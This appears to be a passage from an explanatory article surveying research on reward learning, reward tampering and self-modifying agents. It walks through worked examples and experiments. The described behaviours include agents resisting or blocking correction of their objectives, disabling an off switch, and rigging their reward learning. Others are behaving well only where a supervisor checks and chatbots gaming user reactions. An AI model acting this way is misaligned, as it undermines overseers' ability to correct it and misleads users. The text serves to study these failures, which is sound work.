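| Prior | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | The process ρ |
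|---|---|---|---|
| Parents always agree | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| All four environments equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | riggable |

ρ and the arrows in the first graph do not change across the three cases, but only the first prior justifies redrawing the graph with an arrow from μ to R.

Whether the process is uninfluenceable also depends on whose prior is used. Suppose the child believes its parents always agree, but they in fact disagree. Under the child's prior, the process is uninfluenceable, and the child has no reason to prefer asking one parent over the other. But its career still depends on which parent it asks, and a designer familiar with the parents could predict this.

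### Reversing a goal without rigging it

Unriggability only concerns an average, so an agent can satisfy it and still reverse what it was supposed to learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, the agent plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. When it plays white, its reward is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. When it plays black, its reward is 1 minus the reward for white. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

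The agent gets the reward function for white on heads without the swap and on tails with it. The probability is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent gets its reward when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win half the games it tries to win, and we ignore draws, swapping raises its expected reward from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

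### How close the two conditions are

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The counterpart may use a different set of environments and a different prior, but it predicts the same observations after every history and action, and it has the same expected reward function e(h) after every complete history. A policy's expected reward depends on ρ only through e(h), so the same policies are optimal for both.

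The new set can always consist of all deterministic environments. Each specifies a response to every sequence of actions, including sequences the agent never tries. In most problems there are more such environments than histories, which leaves plenty of freedom to choose an η that fits.

For the parents who answer independently, one suitable η assigns these reward functions:

- In μ_BB: 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, worth 14.5.
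- In μ_BD and μ_DB: 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D, worth 5.5.
- In μ_DD: 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B, worth −3.5.

If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in μ_BB or μ_BD, and the average is (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10. If she says "doctor", the average is (5.5 − 3.5)/2 = 1. The father's answers give the same results, so the child behaves as before. But when both parents favour banking, the supposedly correct reward function now penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent intended.

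The theorem therefore guarantees that the behaviour matches, but not that the agent is learning a fact anyone wanted it to learn. It also applies to the chess example, where some uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward functions, and an agent with that process would choose to swap too.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives the parents example a simpler counterpart, which it calls the ghost scenario. This scenario has only two environments. In one the child hears "banker" whichever parent it asks, and in the other it hears "doctor". With suitable probabilities, every history is as likely as in the original example.

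The two versions behave differently if the child gets extra information. Suppose that all four environments are equally likely and the child then learns that its mother would say "banker". Asking her is now worth 10, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. In the ghost scenario, the same discovery would also settle the father's answer. New information can therefore make an unriggable process riggable, while its uninfluenceable counterpart stays unriggable.

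### Giving up reward to rig the process

An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that scores lower than an alternative under every one of its reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues return to the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. Asking her now gives 9 under R_B and 0 under R_D, while asking the father gives 10 and 1 respectively. Asking the father is better under both, but the child still asks the mother, because it will then score itself by R_B and get 9. If it asked the father, it would score itself by R_D and get 1.

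They prove that with an unriggable process, an optimal policy is never certain to score worse than some other policy under every reward function the agent might learn. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled, replacing each with another while preserving averages, so that the optimal policy incurs such a loss. A riggable process may therefore cause no visible harm with its present reward functions but would cause visible harm with others.

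### Learning what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any process uninfluenceable, using a fixed default policy π₀. The agent learns which reward function ρ *would* have selected if the agent had followed π₀. In each environment, the rule is

η₀(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · ρ(R | h),

where the sum runs over complete histories.

They illustrate an uninfluenceable learning process with an envelope. An agent has such a process if it is told to maximize the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago. If its instructions refer to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward function. If they refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

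In the parents example, the default could be to ask the mother. The child then wants to know what she would say, and asking the father is useful only if his answer is evidence about hers.

The repair works because the designer fixes π₀ in advance. If the agent could choose π₀ based on its own reward, the problem would return. A child whose parents disagree would choose "ask the mother" as its default, because that leads to the easier reward function.

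A fixed default can also be useless. If π₀ asks neither parent and ρ stays evenly divided without an answer, η₀ is evenly divided in every environment. The agent would then go into banking even if both parents would have said "doctor".

Another repair by Armstrong and colleagues, which is purely algebraic, adds a correction to the reward function so that the expected reward function after every action equals the one expected under the default policy. Suppose one action always leads to R, and another leads to R or R′ with equal probability. If the default is the first action, the correction replaces the second action's outcomes with 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ and 1/2 R + 1/2 R′, which average to R. The process is then unriggable, but one of its possible results puts a negative weight on R′, which neither original reward function did.

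### The experiments with Q-learning

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a grid of twelve squares. The money is one square north of the agent's starting point, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west, and the mother two squares east. Entering the money square gives a reward of 10 under R_B, and entering the stethoscope square gives a reward of 1 under R_D. Every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both functions. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. Until then, the agent assigns equal probability to the two functions.

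The experiment compared a standard agent, which uses ρ, with a counterfactual agent whose default policy is to walk to the mother. Both agents used Q-learning and chose a random action 10% of the time. Episodes lasted at most ten steps, and each setup was run 1,000 times. The agent's state combined its location with one of three beliefs about its reward function, giving 36 states. The table shows the value of the policies the agents learned.

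| Prior | Standard agent, by its own process | Standard agent, if the mother is right | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents always agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents end up with the money. The counterfactual agent knows what the mother would say, so it goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent also knows what she would say, but it spends five turns asking her because its reward function becomes R_B only if it has actually asked.

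In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking because either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it with a reward function that gives little reward. It stays evenly divided and takes the money instead, scoring 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own process. In the earlier version of the example, a child whose parents both say "doctor" couldn't rig the process because it had to ask one of them. Here the process is riggable because the agent can choose to ask nobody.

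In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. When the parents agree, it scores 9.7 or 0.7, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent takes the longer trip to the mother.

These results depend on the assumption that the mother is right, which the default policy also uses. If the father were right instead, the standard agent in the third row would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The experiment shows that ordinary Q-learning produces both the pointless question and the refusal to ask without anyone programming them in, but it doesn't help a designer decide which parent to trust.

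### Putting the user's preferences into the environment

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) studies the same problem with a different graph. In its example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area, and the user may like or dislike each kind of object. The agent can learn the user's preferences by visiting an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. A simple reward model treats either one's answer as correct.

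Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and the user is equally likely to value each at +1 or −1. If the agent asks the expert, it delivers only what the user likes and receives an average reward of 1. If it asks the fool, it delivers both objects and records a reward of 2, but the user's average benefit is 0. Everitt and Hutter call the agent's reason to prefer the fool a feedback tampering incentive, and Armstrong and colleagues consider riggability a similar idea.

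In Everitt and Hutter's graph, each observation has two parts: the *data*, which are informative about the reward function, and the *state*, which the reward function scores. A hidden node Θ* represents the user's true reward function and has an arrow to the data.

*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) translates between the two graphs. It first extends R and ρ to partial histories, because Everitt and Hutter's agent receives a reward at every step. Their rule for estimating a reward function from the data then corresponds to ρ. From the agent's viewpoint, Θ* is another hidden fact about the world, so Armstrong's μ corresponds to Everitt and Hutter's environment and Θ* together.

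If the process is uninfluenceable, the pair (μ, η) in Armstrong's graph plays the same role as the environment and Θ* in Everitt and Hutter's, but the individual variables don't correspond. Armstrong's μ includes the facts about the user, which Everitt and Hutter's environment does not, and his η contains less than Θ* because it is only the rule that turns those facts into a reward function.

The user's preferences are an unknown with a prior, and neither the agent nor the designer chooses them. In Everitt and Hutter's uninfluenceable design, the reward depends directly on these preferences, written Θ*. If the agent knows that a user approves of everything, it learns nothing about Θ* from that user's approval and so has no reason to seek it.

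Nobody observes Θ*, so the agent can't learn from experience how the data depend on the user's true preferences, and the designer has to specify this. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the designer wrongly treats the expert and the fool as equally credible, so the agent may ask both and average their answers. The counterfactual design avoids this problem if the agent can learn how the user's feedback is produced and if the same mechanisms would operate under the default policy, but it can require a lot of computation.

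In a comment on Armstrong's post, Ryan Carey offered what he called a guess about how the two conditions relate to ideas from statistics. An individual treatment effect is the difference an action makes in a single case, and an average treatment effect is the mean over all cases. Carey suggested that uninfluenceability is like requiring the agent's decision to have no individual effect on the reward function, while the weaker condition requires no average effect. (He wrote "riggability" for the weaker condition, but his description fits unriggability.)

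The guess fits the case where the parents answer independently. In μ_BD, asking the mother instead of the father changes the result from R_D to R_B. In μ_DB it does the reverse, and in the other two environments it makes no difference. The average effect across the four environments is zero.

It needs a qualification, though. If the unseen coin is showing heads, looking at it changes the agent's belief from evenly divided to certain. An uninfluenceable process therefore lets the agent's actions change its *estimate* of the reward function in individual cases, but not the reward function it is estimating.

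### Whether a real process can be uninfluenceable

One of two views in forum discussions of these definitions is that uninfluenceability is an obvious requirement that existing methods already meet. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In its cooperative form, an agent tries to maximize a reward function that only the human knows. Both treat the human's values as a fact that exists before the agent acts, so an agent that updates correctly on the evidence cannot rig the learning process.

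Sceptics reply that part of this fact doesn't exist yet. People form detailed preferences about the long-term future by reflecting, and an agent can influence how they reflect. A method that treats the final preferences as a cause of earlier behaviour will then infer the wrong ones. One answer is that the preferences are already implicit in how a person's brain works, since otherwise the person would have no reason to care where their reflection leads.

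Separating the kinds of preference narrows the disagreement. Someone's wish to be comfortable, or to stay in control of their machines, plausibly exists when the agent starts learning, but their considered view of how the universe should develop may not exist yet.

A learning process can have a prior and an update rule and still be influenceable. Suppose an agent starts out giving equal probability to a reward function that favors cake and one that favors death, and updates on what its programmer says. If the agent can pressure the programmer, it can rig this process, even though the process looks like Bayesian learning. To prevent this, the update has to account for the possibility that the agent caused the programmer's answer.

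*Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives another example of this failure, in which a bot manages access to the private part of a forum and lets in users who know the password. The learning process is uninfluenceable as long as the bot only checks passwords or asks users for them. But if the bot can also tell users the password, knowing it no longer shows that they have a right to enter, and a bot whose reward depends on correct passwords gains by giving the password away.

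Armstrong and colleagues concede to the sceptics that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Allowing modifications lets people correct a mistaken reward function, but it also gives the agent a way to influence that function. To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers must therefore work out a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

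An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI trying to learn whether humans prefer cake or death meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If it immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, it has a proper learning process, because the answer reveals a fact about the guard and human preferences combined. But half the time the AI concludes the opposite of what humans want.

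Identifying the truthful guard first and then believing that guard is a more careful plan, but it is riggable. If the AI expects the guard to say "cake" but would find "death" easier to provide, it can put off asking indefinitely or force the guard to change the answer.

A comment under the same post raises a more basic objection. Suppose the reward function measures how much a human teacher smiles, and ρ selects it after every history. The agent can't affect which reward function it has, so the process meets both conditions, but the agent could still drug the teacher to make them smile more. The commenter concludes that the mathematical property doesn't guarantee what its name suggests, and would prefer graphs that represent the teacher's state of mind separately. The commenter also warns that using a prior that rules out influence, in a world where influence is possible, may build strange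 and unsafe assumptions into the agent.

The objection is correct, and it shows that whether a process counts as influenceable depends on what the modeller calls the reward function. The child's process can be rewritten as a single fixed reward function that gives 10 for hearing "banker" and 1 for hearing "doctor". The child behaves exactly as before, but the new process is uninfluenceable because there is nothing left to learn. As Armstrong and colleagues note, you cannot tell from the combined reward a process produces whether the process is riggable. Someone first has to separate what the user wants from the evidence about it.

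### Systems that learn from their users' reactions

Developers have since proposed and built systems where this separation is hard to make. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal for a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and step counts. Like ρ, this network is a function of the history, which includes user messages that depend partly on the agent's own messages.

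In Meta's AI chatbot, users can press and hold on a reply and select a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts these reactions. Its developers trained it on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and whether the user gave a Love reaction. They oversampled the positive cases to make up 10% of the data. They trained the chatbot's policy with this reward model and two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

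Love reactions tend to cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation on a warm note. A chatbot that maximizes the predicted reaction therefore has some incentive to steer towards warm goodbyes, whether or not they help anyone.

If the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, every conversation leads to the same reward function. This learning process is formally uninfluenceable, like the one that always rewards smiles, but the chatbot can still gain by eliciting reactions. If the developers later retrain the reward model on conversations with the new chatbot, the reward function also depends on what the earlier policy did, so R is a descendant of π in a graph that covers both rounds. If each round of training optimises only for that round's rewards, the chatbot can influence the reward function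 without having been optimised to do so.

The policy can also affect *who* gives the feedback, just as the child chose which parent to ask. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) concerns such a case. Suppose half of all users approve only of answer A and half only of answer B. An assistant that slightly favours A may attract an audience in which 60% prefer A. Feedback from that audience then gives A a 60% approval rate and B a 40% rate, although the population is evenly split. A rival that started out favouring B would learn that B has the higher approval rate.

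*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) connects competition for audiences with misalignment in language models, and points to growing evidence that optimising models with simulated users is promising. Training against a simulated user doesn't change any real person's opinions, which removes one of the problems described here, but the model still has the same reason to say whatever the simulated user will approve of.

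Designers can also try to make the feedback more informative. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when a small language model learns from user feedback on the job and when it gets worse. In one version of its method, a language model scores each user reaction as 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for needing adjustment or 0 for wrong, with a separate label for unclear cases. A later version first filters out reactions that are not clear verdicts on the result, including sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort, and then scores the rest.

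This filter resembles an agent that ignores the fool because it knows he approves of everything. It can discard thanks that a polite user would have given anyway. But the scorer works from the user's reaction, so it has no direct way to detect when a clear and sincere verdict comes from someone the assistant has misled about the result.

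## Modelling policies that can change later

In the graphs so far, someone chose π before the agent acted, and it stayed the same. Real policies can change while the agent is acting. A technician can install new software on the greenhouse controller, a power surge can damage the chip that stores its program, and a capable agent may be able to rewrite its own code. A modeller who includes such changes has to decide how much of the future the agent's present choice determines.

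### A policy node for each time step

In a 2018 report on Bayesian agents, Everitt and Hutter give the policy a separate node at each time step. πₜ specifies how the agent at time t would respond to any future sequence of observations if nothing else interfered with it. It has an arrow to the action Aₜ and another to the next policy, πₜ₊₁, which also has arrows from the state and the action. The rule for the next policy is

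P(πₜ₊₁ | πₜ, Wₜ, Aₜ).

This rule belongs to the environment, so the agent doesn't choose it. If the rule always copies πₜ, the graph describes the same process as one with a single policy node.

Learning does not count as a change of policy here. A controller that waters less after a week of wet readings is still following πₜ, because πₜ already specifies what to do after such a week. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* about Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard value-based algorithms. The action these algorithms prefer in a given state changes as they learn, but a single rule mapping histories to actions describes the whole process. The new arrows represent influences that bypass the observations, such as the power surge.

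### Scoring an action that replaces the policy

Suppose the controller can run its pump today at full pressure, which earns a reward of 1, or at normal pressure, which earns 0. Full pressure also overheats the chip and replaces the policy with one that keeps the valve shut. Over the remaining days, the original policy would earn 5 and the replacement would earn 0.

The analyst can evaluate a policy π with either of two interventions. The first, do(πₜ = π), sets only today's policy and lets the rule above determine the later ones. The second, do(πₜ:∞ = π), sets today's policy and all later ones, which removes every arrow into the later policy nodes. Everitt and Hutter call the first evaluation *self-corruption aware* and the second *self-corruption unaware*.

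| Evaluation | Full pressure | Normal pressure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware: do(πₜ:∞ = π) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 | full pressure |
| Aware: do(πₜ = π) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 | normal pressure |

Both rows have the same graph, probabilities and rewards, and differ only in which policy nodes the analysis treats as free. The unaware agent calculates a value of 6 but earns 1.

The unaware agent may still know what heat does to the chip. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose model of the world includes changes to itself could evaluate its options as if those changes never happened. The error, if it is one, is in the intervention rather than the agent's beliefs.

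If full pressure earned nothing extra, the unaware agent would score both options at 5 and be indifferent to losing its policy. The aware agent would score them at 0 and 5. Suppose a technician will install the replacement tomorrow, and the controller could prevent this by taking an action that lowers its score by 2. The aware agent compares 5 − 2 = 3 with 0, so it has a reason to resist. The unaware agent compares 3 with 5, and would not accept any reduction in its score to keep its policy.

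The aware agent resists only changes that would be losses under its present objective. If the new software would earn 8 over the remaining days, the aware agent would give up as much as 3 to get it, while the unaware agent would give up nothing. Everitt and Hutter therefore see uses for both. An aware agent has a reason to guard against hackers and to be careful when improving itself. An unaware agent doesn't mind its designers correcting its errors, but has no interest in improving itself. If it has built other agents to help it, correcting its own objective may also leave theirs uncorrected.

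The designer's calculation can differ from the agent's. A designer sets the first policy, which may later change, so Everitt and Hutter measure an agent's value to its designer with do(π₁ = π), using the designer's utility function. Such a designer may still prefer to build an unaware agent. If the technician's replacement is a correction that the designer values at 9, against 5 for the original policy, an agent that would accept a loss to block it is worth less to the designer than one that would not.

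Everitt and Hutter also note that the unaware agent's behaviour can be described in two ways. The agent may be maximizing its utility incompetently, since it gives up 5 to gain 1, or it may be competently pursuing preferences that place no value on keeping its policy. We can't tell from its actions alone which description is right.

### What agents do when they can rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues (2016) study an extreme case, in which every action consists of something the agent does in the world and a name for the policy it will use at the next step, such as the text of a computer program. The action can't contain the policy itself, because a policy assigns an action to every history, so there would always be more policies than actions. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent can't choose them.

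In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next *utility function* instead, and its next policy is whatever best serves that function. A new question then arises, which is whether the present utility function or the future one scores the future. This gives three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will continue. This is the unaware evaluation.
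- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the future with the policies it will actually have. This is the aware evaluation.

Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose normal play earns 0.6 per move on average, each later move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and after the change the program plays at random and earns 0.1 per move by the original utility function. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so normal play is worth 6. If the program can still make one good move while it changes its utility function, the three evaluations are as follows.

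| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each row. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal after every history, because no policy can score higher. After the switch, the agent's utility no longer depends on chess. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving its score, but it may instead be indifferent to being shut down.

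The ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not its future policy is replaced. It therefore has no reason to damage itself, but also no reason to avoid it, and may do so by accident.

Under the realistic agent's theorem, if the agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the *original* utility function. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so adopting a policy that does worse than the original after any of them would have a lower expected utility than keeping the original. An optimal agent would not do this, so its next policy is as good as the first, and the same argument applies to each policy after that. The guarantee covers only situations that arise, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for histories the agent will never reach.

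Bill Hibbard had already proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only if this strictly increases the value it expects, and he showed that it will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues object that this result depends largely on requiring a strict increase. An ignorant agent with the same rule would also leave itself alone, because it expects no gain from changing. Their own theorem lets the agent break ties in any way, so it shows that *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense, whereas Hibbard showed that a safe one exists.

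The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions will change it and how. It also assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions about the world depend on these changes. Under these assumptions, designers don't need to penalize self-modification. A penalty could discourage useful changes, such as rewriting a program to run faster.

The benefit of staying faithful to the original utility function depends on how good that function is, and Everitt and colleagues list three cases in which this faithfulness causes trouble. If the designers made a mistake in the function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the agent is supposed to revise its utility function as it learns what people want, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. And if its designers make it explore more than its own beliefs recommend, to compensate for a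 bad prior, it may remove the extra exploration because exploring lowers its expected utility. The chess program could also still alter the chessboard software to report wins, because that changes its observations and not its utility function.

### When the reward function changes

The 2021 version of Everitt and Hutter's reward tampering paper applies the same distinction to agents whose reward function can change while they run. Its example is another grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the program that computes the reward initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. Two squares also switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them.

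A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes the reward it will receive, whatever function produces it. Its best plan is to set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and then collect both. The remedy is to have the agent score the predicted future by its current reward function, so that changing the function no longer raises the score. This idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite all of their own code.

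This leaves open which policy the agent expects to follow later, so there are again two versions. The aware version predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. In the example, it avoids both the user and the switches and keeps collecting rocks. The unaware version plans as if it will always serve its present reward function. It doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, so the user corrects it on its way and it ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

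(Everitt and Hutter now call the two versions "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time inconsistency. An agent is time-inconsistent if its later actions undo its earlier ones, for example by clearing away the rocks it has just delivered to make room for diamonds.)

The unaware and aware agents need different graphs. In the unaware agent's graph, one decision maker controls all the actions and has one objective. In the aware agent's graph, each time step has its own decision maker with its own reward function, and a decision maker can influence later ones only by affecting the state or their reward functions. The unaware agent only has to predict states of the world, while the aware agent also has to predict how its reward function will change, and it works backwards from the last step to find what each later decision maker would do.

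Awareness alone does not protect the reward function. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter observe that an aware agent that maximizes the reward it receives will try to keep that aim, but has no reason to preserve the function that computes the reward, because its aim is the same whichever function does so. The modeller has to choose separately which reward function evaluates the future and which policies choose the actions in it.

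The conclusions about agents that use their present reward function assume that certain arrows are missing from the causal graph. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The rewards it assigns must depend only on the state of the world, not on what the reward function will be later. Under these two assumptions, the unaware agent has no reason to influence its future reward function. For the aware agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. The aware agent's only reason to influence its reward function is then to preserve it.

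Everitt and Hutter show how the assumptions can fail. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's corrections reveal something about the world, an aware agent might provoke a correction to learn from it. Everitt and Hutter do not expect the assumptions to hold fully in many settings, and recommend checking them case by case.

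### When something overrides the chosen action

The agents described so far plan ahead with a model of the world. Most learning algorithms don't specify whether to set one policy node or all of them, so their behaviour depends on how they learn. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked out which algorithms act as if they set one node and which act as if they set all of them.

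"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" introduces the modified-action Markov decision process, which adds to the ordinary process a rule P_A(a | π, s) for the probability that action a is *executed* in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary Markov decision process, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s). The rule can differ from this when a safety filter blocks some actions, a motor is worn, a supervisor steps in, or a compressed copy of the policy runs in its place. It may depend on the whole policy, including what the policy would do in other states.

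Three of the algorithms they study store an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After executing a in state s, receiving the reward R and reaching the state s′, each one moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

- Q-learning uses R plus the highest estimate for any action in s′.
- *Virtual Sarsa* uses R plus the estimate for an action drawn from the policy in s′, whether or not the agent gets to execute it.
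- *Empirical Sarsa* uses R plus the estimate for the action actually executed in s′.

(These descriptions leave out the discount normally applied to later estimates.) The last two extend ordinary Sarsa in different ways, and are identical when nothing modifies the actions.

In the greenhouse example, we can treat the remaining days as one later decision in which the right action earns 5. After the chip has overheated, the controller executes this action only one time in ten, whatever its policy specifies, and otherwise earns 0. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both estimate the value of full pressure as 1 + 5 = 6, because their estimates are calculated as if the right action will follow. Empirical Sarsa estimates it as 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. All three estimate the value of normal pressure as 5, so Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose full pressure, which damages the chip, while Empirical Sarsa chooses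 normal pressure.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if nothing ever modified the agent's actions. Both proofs require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, and the proof for Virtual Sarsa also requires the agent to come to choose its highest-rated actions. The first condition is why the example gives the damaged controller its one chance in ten. If the controller never executed the right action, the learner could not discover that the action earns 5.

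Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but they may not have one. In one counterexample, a modification applies only when the policy is certain to choose a particular action. That action looks best except when the policy is certain to choose it.

Evolution strategies, by contrast, try out complete policies and keep the ones that receive the most reward, regardless of how the reward came about. The search is therefore for the policy that is truly best given the modifications, although in practice it can get stuck at a policy that is only better than similar ones.

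Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that can result. An agent may have a reason to steer towards *states* in which modifications reduce its reward less, or to shape its *policy* so that they don't apply. Reward maximization, the objective behind evolution strategies, allows both incentives. Empirical Sarsa allows only the first, because it accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores any that affect the current action. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa allow neither.

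### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small task with a flawed reward function. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and ends up in the other place 10% of the time. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. When the agent reaches reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

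Each algorithm trained for ten million steps, in 100 separate runs, and learned the same policy in every run. The last column follows from the rewards and the 10% chance.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

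Choosing reality and completing the task everywhere, as the supervisor wants, would earn 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa pursue the exploit as if there were no supervisor, and the supervisor stops them nearly every time. Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality turns out badly and avoids it, but doesn't learn that behaving differently in the simulation would help. The evolution strategy finds the policy that behaves well only where the supervisor looks, but needs far more training data.

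The ranking by reward is nearly the reverse of a ranking by safety. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices here because their failure is obvious, so an overseer can see that the reward function is flawed.

Two more tasks come from a set of test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In one, an agent on its way to a goal may be stopped permanently unless it first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, the agent gets a small reward for drinking a bottle of whisky on its path, but then acts mostly at random. In the smaller grid that Langlois and Everitt used, 90% of the agent's actions after drinking were replaced by random ones that tended to lead away from the goal.

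Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. No algorithm did what its designers would want in both tasks, because each either takes modifications into account or doesn't, and nothing in either task indicates whether a modification is a legitimate correction or an injury. The evidence from these tasks is a little weaker than from the first, because some runs of Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between strategies in the off-switch task, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to their fixed learning rate.

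### Whether the split is between on-policy and off-policy learning

An on-policy algorithm estimates the value of the policy it is following, whereas an off-policy algorithm can estimate the value of a different policy. Q-learning is off-policy because it can explore at random while assuming that it will take the best action next. In the 2017 tests, Sarsa, which is on-policy, took changes to its policy into account and Q-learning did not. Leike and colleagues suggested that the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning was the reason. Everitt and Hutter wrote in 2018 that there appeared to be a "clean divide", with off-policy algorithms usually unaware and on-policy ones aware in at least some settings.

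Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already given a counterexample in 2016, when they showed that a modified version of Sarsa ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a more general counterexample, since it is on-policy and converges to the same values as Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt conclude that an algorithm's objective predicts how it responds to modifications, and that whether it is on-policy or off-policy does not.

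A defender of the divide could reply that Virtual Sarsa isn't really on-policy, because it estimates the value of the policy the agent specifies rather than the agent's actual behaviour, which includes the modifications. This explains why Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, but not why Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy, which both learn from what actually happens, produced different policies in the supervision task.

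Another experiment shows further differences among the on-policy methods. An agent chooses among three arms that pay 1, 0 and −1, and the environment makes each arm less likely the more probability the policy gives it. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always pick the first arm and earn −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy puts most of its probability on the worst arm and earns 0.55. REINFORCE, an on-policy policy-gradient method, splits its choices almost evenly between the first two arms and earns the least, −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave explaining its behaviour to future work.

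By 2021, the claim of a clean divide had become much weaker. Everitt and Hutter, citing these results, wrote only that some variants of Sarsa may naturally be aware and that off-policy agents such as Q-learning may naturally be unaware. The evidence comes from tasks with few states, and the convergence proofs cover only learners that store a separate estimate for every state and action, so neither shows how an agent built on a large neural network would respond.

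Whether Q-learning protects the chip depends on which action its designer records. In the greenhouse, it reached the value 6 because it learned from the action the controller *executed*. If the log instead contains the action the policy *chose*, then choosing the right action with an overheated chip earns 5 only one time in ten, so its value is 0.5. Full pressure is then worth 1.5, and Q-learning protects the chip. Recording the chosen action treats the damage as part of how the world responds to a choice, rather than as a change to the choice itself.

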